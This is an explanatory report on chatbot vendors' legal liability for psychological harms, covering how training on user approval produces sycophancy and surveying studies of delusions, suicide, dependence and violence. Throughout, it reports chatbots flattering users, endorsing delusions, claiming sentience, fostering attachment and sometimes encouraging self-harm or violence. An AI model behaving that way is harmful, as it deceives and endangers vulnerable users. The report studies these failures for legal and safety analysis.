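# Legal duties of chatbot vendors for psychological harms that are hard to predict

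## What are consumer chatbots, and why are their failures hard to predict?

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers to the public. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Others are companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. The two overlap because people also confide in general assistants. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million users for ChatGPT alone, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026).

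A chatbot's vendor is the company that develops it, offers it to the public, or both. Lawsuits allege that some chatbots validated users' delusions and cut them off from help. Vendors can argue that nobody could have known which conversation would cause harm. How much this defense should protect them depends partly on the law and partly on how the product works.

Every such chatbot uses a language model, a program fitted to a vast quantity of text. Given a passage, the model calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. In a chat, the passage is the conversation so far, plus any instructions and stored notes that the vendor's software adds. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost access to the start of a conversation.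 Some current models accept more than a million tokens. Nobody writes the replies in advance, so the vendor has no script to search for bad ones.

### How training on approval produces agreement

A model that can only continue text needs further training to become an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this training. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure correctness, safety, and whether users like the reply, among other things.

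People often like to hear that they are right, which makes their approval a risky thing to reward. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback makes it worse. In the idealised version of that training, the probability of reply y to prompt x becomes

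π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and β is how hard the training pushes. A reply gains or loses ground according to its reward and nothing else. Suppose that one reply in five endorses a user's false belief, that endorsements earn a reward of 1 and corrections earn 0, and that β is 1. The share of endorsements then rises from 20% to about 40%, though no engineer asked for flattery. If the model almost never endorsed the belief to begin with, the same reward hardly moves it.

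In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three public collections of human preferences and found that raters favoured the more agreeable reply only weakly, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points depending on the collection. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the open ranking site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a different collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of training a chatbot on human approval therefore depends largely on whose approval the vendor collects and how much weight it gives that approval. OpenAI thinks that an added training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

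### Why the same chatbot gives different replies

Some of the variation is random, because chat software usually picks each token by chance from among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. In the repeated trials of *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a model switched between safe and unsafe handling of the same prompt at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts.

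Small changes in wording can also change a chatbot's answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27 points on average, with increases in 103 of the models. The models had to answer yes or no, and some of the decisions were trivial, but a vendor can hardly test all the ways users might phrase their worries.

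Chatbot safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real transcripts from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and recorded what newer models would have replied at each point. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the same exchange followed 350 earlier messages. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

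Stored memory carries the problem from one conversation into the next. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in systems that extract and save notes than in systems that reread the old chat. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, gives little support to the idea that a longer record of the user makes a chatbot more careful. In the study's high-risk cases, ChatGPT usually already had the crucial fact, such as an ulcer or suicidal thoughts, and adapted its tone and content to it without adding a warning or a referral.

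Finally, the model itself changes. On the transcripts that Moore and colleagues replayed, delusion-related behaviour appeared in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about half of those from the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Differences between models of the same period can be even larger. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with deluded and distressed users. Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, compared with 41% to 61% for four models whose weights anyone can download. Test results can also mislead because researchers mostly reach models through a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use.

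A vendor can therefore know that its chatbot tends to fail in a certain way without knowing which reply will go wrong, much as a hospital can know its infection rate without knowing which patient will fall ill. But the hospital measures that rate in its own wards, while a chatbot vendor's estimate often comes from tests that are shorter, tidier and less personal than real use. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls this mismatch an "evaluation gap" and says model behaviour is often hard to predict "even for developers".

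### Three states of knowledge

"Unpredictable" can mean several things, and the differences matter in law. A risk may be unsuspected, meaning nobody has thought of it. It may be recognised but unmeasured, so people know that this kind of failure happens but not how often. Or it may be measured, so the vendor has an estimate of how often the failure happens and some idea of how far off that estimate could be.

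Environmental policy has long used a similar distinction. The health network CHE (2013) illustrated it with asbestos. Acting in the 1930s, when asbestos was a suspected but uncertain hazard, would have been precaution, while acting once the hazard was known, as it was by the 1990s, was prevention. According to a summary of one European review of such cases by UN-SPIDER, a United Nations disaster-information programme, people have often mistaken "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm" when the relevant research did not exist.

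OpenAI has said that by April 2025 its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in ChatGPT for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured it. The company later reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It has also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people out of 900 million. This estimate does not show how many of them received a bad reply or were harmed by one.

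Unsuspected risks are hard to illustrate except with hindsight. One example may be delusions that build over weeks of continuous chat. When ChatGPT could retain only 3,000 words of a conversation, such chats could hardly take place, so a vendor that raised that limit would have had no record of them to learn from.

A measurement of a chatbot's risk describes one version of the model under one set of conditions. A new memory feature or reward signal can make the measurement outdated, even if the vendor already knows about the risk. The measurement tools are also imprecise. The automated judge that Moore and colleagues used to score replies had an overall accuracy of 77.9% against human labels.

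### A worked example

A hypothetical user has come to believe that the neighbours are spying on their flat, and in their first message they ask a chatbot whether this could be true. The chatbot offers ordinary explanations, asks how the user has been sleeping, and suggests talking to someone they trust. A tester who sent the same message in a new chat would record a pass.

The user does not ask that question again. Over the following days, the user makes practical requests, asking for a table for logging when the lights next door go on, a politer wording for a letter to the landlord, and the meaning of a blinking light on the router. Each reply, read alone, is ordinary help. The simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026) showed this pattern, in which individually harmless replies add up to reinforcement.

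By the hundredth message, the context window holds dozens of replies in which the chatbot has treated the spying as real. The user then writes that their sister must be in on it and asks whether to stop speaking to her. The model continues a transcript in which the assistant has been helping with an investigation, so it may well advise the user to keep their distance from her. A tester who sent the same message in a new chat might see the model pass again.

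Nicholls and colleagues ran a similar experiment using the belief that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models the same role-played conversation, cut off at 0, 50 or 116 turns, followed by the same 12 worrying prompts. Human raters then scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly as the warning signs accumulated. A short test would have understated GPT-4o's risk and missed how firmly the other two models could intervene.

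That experiment was small, with a single reply to each prompt, but real chat logs suggest a similar mechanism. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had gone through delusional episodes. The strongest accumulated influence they found was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones, though this statistical pattern does not prove causation. Longer tests would still not establish the risk for every user. In the simulated conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the same user aim could be fairly safe with one kind of vulnerability and harmful with another.

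### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

If the user in the example came to harm and sued, the usual claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists four things that a claimant must establish:

- **Duty:** the vendor owed the user reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it fell short of that care, perhaps by testing only short conversations.
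- **Causation:** the failure led to the harm.
- **Damage:** the user suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

Causation involves two questions, which some scholars prefer to count separately, according to the UBC Wiki. Factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause is whether the harm was too remote or unexpected for the defendant to be held legally responsible.

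The vendor's knowledge matters throughout. *Elements of a Negligence Claim* (James, 2020), a summary from the Oregon legislature's legal office, includes a duty to protect customers against dangers that a business "knows or should have known" about. "Should have known" refers to constructive knowledge, meaning what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, so a company cannot count on escaping liability because it never looked. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the vendor's position would have recognised the risk of that kind of harm beforehand. Their tests for foreseeability differ.

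Under strict liability, which applies to defective products and certain dangerous activities, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. The claimant must still prove the defect or the dangerous activity and show that it caused the injury.

Both are forms of liability, in which a court decides who pays after someone is hurt and sues. Under regulation, a legislature or agency requires steps in advance, such as testing long conversations or reporting incidents, and can penalise a company that skips them even if nobody has been hurt. The unpredictability of chatbots is a bigger obstacle for a claimant, who has to trace one person's injury to one history of replies, than for a regulator, who can act on the rate of harm across users.

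### The dispute

The case for legal duties is that vendors can foresee the risk without predicting the particular reply. They know that approval-based training, long conversations and stored memory can push models toward agreeing with users, and they alone choose what training rewards and hold the conversation logs. Some models already resist going along with users' delusions, so Nicholls and colleagues call the harm preventable and argue that developers should now have to match the safer models.

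The case against holding vendors liable is that a company can know a chatbot's tendencies without knowing which of several hundred million users is in danger, or what the chatbot should write to that person. "We can't predict every issue," OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode, and some faults come to light only in real use. If the law treated every such fault as a breach, it would punish careful vendors along with careless ones and give them all a reason to turn away distressed users whom a chatbot might have helped.

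## What psychological harms have been reported, and do chatbots cause them?

Clinicians, researchers and claimants have linked chatbots to four kinds of psychological harm: suicide and self-harm, delusions and mania, emotional dependence, and violence towards other people. Researchers can run experiments on dependence because mild forms are common and appear within weeks. Delusions, suicide attempts and violent acts are much rarer, and it would be unethical to try to provoke them, so the evidence comes mostly from medical records, chat logs, lawsuits and news reports. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles by topic. Of these, 36 dealt with dependence and only 7 with delusions or psychosis, while 32 were general discussions with no new data.

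### How many users show signs of distress

The largest counts come from vendors. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. Multiplying the two gives the following numbers of people.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
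|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since some users show more than one sign.

OpenAI warns that a system looking for something this rare will also flag many people who are well. Suppose, hypothetically, that 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the software detects 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000 people. The total of 560,000 would match OpenAI's 0.07%, but more than two in five of the people flagged would not be ill, and the software would miss 80,000 people who are.

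OpenAI's percentages are compatible with ChatGPT causing a great deal of harm or very little, because even a perfect count would not show how many of these people would have been ill without it. People developed psychosis long before chatbots existed, and any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill. Suppose that ChatGPT brought on the illness in one in twenty of the 400,000. It would have harmed 20,000 people, but the other 380,000 would have been ill anyway. To detect the difference, researchers would have to know the background rate among ChatGPT's users to within about 5%, and OpenAI says that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The count also would not reveal harm to people whose existing illness ChatGPT made worse, because they would be counted either way.

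Sharma and colleagues, half of them at Anthropic, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. The researchers could seldom see what happened afterwards, but they did find users who had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude validated. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which adds to the concern about training on users' approval.

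### Why heavy users might be unwell anyway

In several surveys, heavy AI users report worse mental health than other people. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 20,847 people gave in spring 2025. Among daily AI users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income, daily users had 29% higher odds of having these symptoms.

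AI use could be causing the depression, depressed people might turn to AI more often, or something else, such as losing a job, could lead to both. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are "equally consistent" with the depression coming first. Studies that follow people over time help distinguish between these explanations. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health.

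Reverse causation is especially hard to rule out for mania. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas. If that person writes to a chatbot for four nights and arrives at hospital on the fifth day, the log will show intense use before the diagnosis even if the mania caused the use rather than the other way round.

How a study selects people or conversations can also make its results misleading. Chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them cannot show how many others had similar chats and came to no harm. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, shows how large the effect of selection can be. The researchers picked out passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and 86.2% of its replies there showed delusion-related behaviour. When they gave the same passages to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure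 fell to 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had chosen the passages for being harmful.

Some reported cases are also likely to be coincidences, because so many people use chatbots. In an American Psychological Association survey covered in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of psychologists said they had patients who used AI. Many people who fall ill will have used a chatbot recently, even if it didn't contribute to their illness.

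A chatbot may also worsen an illness that it did not cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His doctors attributed the episode to a substance, but his chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. He might have accepted treatment sooner without the chatbot, or he might have been just as ill. Nobody can tell which from a single case, because nobody can observe how the same week would have gone without the chats.

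### Delusions and mania

A delusion is a belief that does not give way to contrary evidence. Delusions are common in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought. Journalists and some clinicians speak of "AI psychosis" when such symptoms begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, though it is not a recognised diagnosis. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collected 35 reported cases. Such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, but they cannot establish that it did, as another review, *The Parallel Consultation*, points out.

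Two teams have looked for cases more systematically by searching health records. In Denmark, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found these terms in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. The most common harm was delusions, in 11 patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks these cases are "the tip of the iceberg", since the search could find only what clinicians had written down. The team also says that the study does not document a direct causal link, and that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them.

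The other search, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), covered notes on 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. For comparison, it also identified 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for ordinary things such as looking up recipes.

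Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis makes people particularly vulnerable. Another possibility is that clinicians ask more questions about a first episode and so record more about what preceded it. Most of the 28 had earlier psychiatric problems, since 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

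Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's known sycophancy could explain this, but so could more people using chatbots and more clinicians asking about them. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They also describe their prevalence figure of 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison is weak because their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in one week.

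Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, which health records leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, though this may be because people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to write such messages.

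These logs show that chatbots repeatedly endorsed and elaborated on delusions. They come from a small group of people, many of whom the researchers found through a support group, and the *DelusionEval* tests use the same logs. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about users in general.

Simulated users avoid some of these problems. A researcher can present the same vulnerable "user" to several models, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the models. *SimAI* (2026) ran 42 simulated users against GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found failures like those psychologists had found by role-playing users. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a script in which the delusions gradually worsened and came to include the AI itself, and sorted the models' behaviour over time into four patterns. Such tests can show that a model causes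 worse replies, but not that those replies harm a person's health, because the users are simulated. *AI Psychosis*, whose simulated users came from Reddit posts, cautions that its scores measure delusion-related language and that two language models in conversation may reinforce each other in ways a real person would not. *SimAI* recommends checking simulated results against role-play by experts and, where it is ethical, against real conversations.

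Newer models generally do better, but the improvement is uneven. In the *DelusionEval* replays, delusion-related behaviour was far more common in replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and a version of Grok 4.20 (about 70%) than in those from GPT-5.4. Among Anthropic's models, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Published tests also lag behind the products. *SimAI* appeared in November 2026, but its three models date from 2024 or 2025.

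### Suicide and self-harm

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced users' suicidal thoughts before their deaths. Diel and colleagues treat these as unproven allegations that cannot show how common such cases are or what caused them. The Danish health records add little evidence, because only six of the 38 patients were in the category of suicidality or self-harm.

The most direct evidence again comes from the chat logs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues manually confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9% (about seven). One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. The log cannot show whether different replies would have prevented the death.

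Tests suggest that vendors have reduced these failures. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and judged an updated GPT-5's replies acceptable 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer mental health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. What counts as an acceptable reply is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

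OpenAI also reports that its latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In the *DelusionEval* replays, however, failures to discourage self-harm became more common as the conversation grew. The results may differ because OpenAI's published comparison of long conversations concerned users who asked for self-harm instructions, and refusing such a request is easier for a model than detecting a person's despair and arguing against it. In the shorter replays, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm to the user or others in 63.2% of the replies scored, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from a different family.

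Dangerous replies to suicidal users are therefore well documented. But none of these studies compares suicide attempts or deaths among chatbot users with those among similar people who don't use chatbots. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are already at risk, and the conversation may help or hurt them. In one small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, using ChatGPT for three weeks reduced depressive symptoms compared with no treatment. Overall, chatbots could increase or reduce suicides.

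### Emotional dependence

Here researchers have run randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance. The groups start out alike on average, so selection and reverse causation cannot explain a difference between them at the end.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised less with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, and the paper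 mentions holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

People usually cite this trial for its finding that participants who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so that comparison was not randomised, and growing loneliness may have led some of them to chat more. The randomised comparisons were less alarming. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT became less dependent than people who typed, and people who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people with a free choice of topic. Participants also used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged about 28, far less than people who chat for hours every night.

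In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied heavy users. They used software to classify more than 3 million real conversations for emotional content and surveyed 4,076 users. They also compared random users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Average results across all users could therefore look fine even if this small group was doing badly. The study does not show whether heavy use made people dependent or dependent people became heavy users.

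The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment that varied a chatbot's personality, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding a set of numbers called a steering vector to the model's internal calculations. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had only a single conversation.

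The warmer versions raised separation distress, meaning sadness when the conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones. They raised reliance on the chatbot by nearly 3 points. Participants also rated the warm versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues liken this pattern to the early stages of dependence, when people go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

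Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot, its warmth caused the extra attachment. It is less clear whether that attachment is an injury, since a 6-point rise in sadness at saying goodbye is much less serious than a life that revolves around a chatbot. The experiment is still relevant to commercial products, because attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm on the researchers' scale.

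Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed closely involved with their chatbots reported lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The effects were small. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, so the isolation may have come before the chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by then, and their well-being at that point is unknown.

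A smaller trial is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for most people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss serious harm to one participant in a hundred.

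### Violence towards others

Evidence on violence is the thinnest, and much of it is anecdotal. A clinical review, *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, calls it limited. In January 2026 The New York Times reported on interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to a summary, *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. One California psychiatrist had seen two violent crimes that AI had influenced. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) reports that these two cases were among about 30 people the psychiatrist had evaluated in a year. Because this psychiatrist often assesses people involved in legal cases, that proportion can't be used to estimate the risk among ordinary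 users.

The chat logs contain 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 33.3% in one part of the paper and 17% in another. Either would be a serious failure rate, but both are based on a few dozen messages from people who were already deluded. In the *DelusionEval* replays, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when given more of the earlier conversation, which lends the concern some support. The replays do not show that anyone acted on what a chatbot wrote.

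### Which studies could show causation

Researchers could not ethically study delusions and suicide by assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot known to flatter them. But a vendor about to release a safer model could choose at random which users get it first, then compare signs of crisis in that group with those in the group still waiting. People who were already ill would be spread evenly between the groups, so selection and reverse causation would not produce a difference. To detect worsening as well as new illness, the researchers would have to measure how severe each person's symptoms became, not just count cases.

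When researchers cannot randomly assign people to use a chatbot, they can partly make up for this by studying a sudden change to the product, because a user's illness does not cause a vendor to update its software. Suppose that hospital admissions for mania rose among a chatbot's users in the months after it became more sycophantic and fell after the vendor corrected it, while admissions among similar people who used other chatbots did not change in this way. Reverse causation would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need chat logs linked to health records, with patients' consent, and a very large number of users, since the outcomes are rare. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and examine their chat logs, but vendors hold most of those logs.

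### How firm the evidence is

Emotional dependence has the best causal evidence, though only for its mild forms. A chatbot's warmth makes people more attached to it, but the evidence that this attachment damages their lives is correlational, and the measured effects are small.

Chatbots have certainly endorsed and built on people's delusions, and they have probably made some existing illnesses worse. The logs, the clinicians' judgments and the experiments on model behaviour all support this, though each has gaps. There is much less evidence, including three patients at Vanderbilt, that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were previously well.

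Firm evidence shows that chatbots have given dangerous replies about suicide, but their effect on the number of attempts and deaths is unknown. There are too few cases of violence to tell whether chatbot users are at higher risk than other people.

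## What did vendors and researchers know, and when?

Most of the evidence about delusions and suicidal users dates from 2025 and 2026, when hundreds of millions of people already used chatbots. Courts generally judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted, so it matters which warnings came earlier and who gave them. Public research shows what a vendor could have read, and a company's own statement shows what it knew when it published the statement, though it may have known much sooner. The claims in a lawsuit's complaint, however detailed, are only allegations until a court has tested them.

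### Warnings before ChatGPT

The earliest public research concerns ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. ELIZA picked out keywords and turned the user's sentence into a question, so it could answer a statement beginning "I am" with a question beginning "How long have you been". Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In 1976 he wrote that very short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

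Weizenbaum seems to have meant that users mistakenly believed the program understood them, not that they were ill. Some of his colleagues saw no danger in this. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted such programs to provide therapy, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought this would be moral if it cured people. Later vendors could learn from ELIZA that people will confide in a very crude machine, but not that doing so hurts them.

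By 2021, researchers at companies that built language models were describing more specific harms. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue by researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind, warned that people who treat these systems as human may rely on them too much or use them unsafely. It noted that a model's false statements could strengthen an unfounded opinion the user already held. It also reported that medical practitioners had asked a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should end their life, and the chatbot had answered that they should. To illustrate how a model might encourage violence, the researchers invented a reply telling someone who keeps fighting with their wife that "physical escalation" helps.

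*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a conversational model, warned that people might attribute human qualities to a system that learns by imitating human conversation. It called research into such risks vital as the technology grew more capable. Both papers are public research, but they are also evidence of what the companies knew, because the companies' own staff wrote them.

### Delusions and flattery in 2023

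In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who later led the search of Danish health records, published an editorial warning that chatbots could push vulnerable users into psychosis. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, recalls that the idea sounded speculative then. Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, agrees that his concern was "merely based on speculation" and names sycophancy as the likely mechanism.

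Two months after the first editorial, researchers at Anthropic, itself a vendor, published evidence that chatbots did agree too readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers said they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer in another test, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like them.

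To find out why, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. When the researchers optimised replies against the scoring model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

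These experiments involved trivia, poems and arguments, and the researchers did not study anyone's mental health. But a vendor that read the paper alongside Østergaard's editorial would have known that chatbots tend to agree with users, and that a psychiatrist thought some users might be ill enough for this to harm them. The vendor would not have had a confirmed case linking a chatbot's agreement to a user's illness.

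### Emotional reliance and a lawsuit over a death in 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card*, its account of the model's safety testing, that August. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as telling it that this was their last day together. OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign" but that it wanted to investigate what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that friendship with a chatbot might help lonely people but weaken healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers personal details could encourage over-reliance and dependence.

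In this statement, OpenAI itself identifies a harm and some features that might cause it. The company followed up with studies of ChatGPT use by Fang, Phang and their colleagues, which appeared in 2025, when GPT-4o had been on the market for most of a year.

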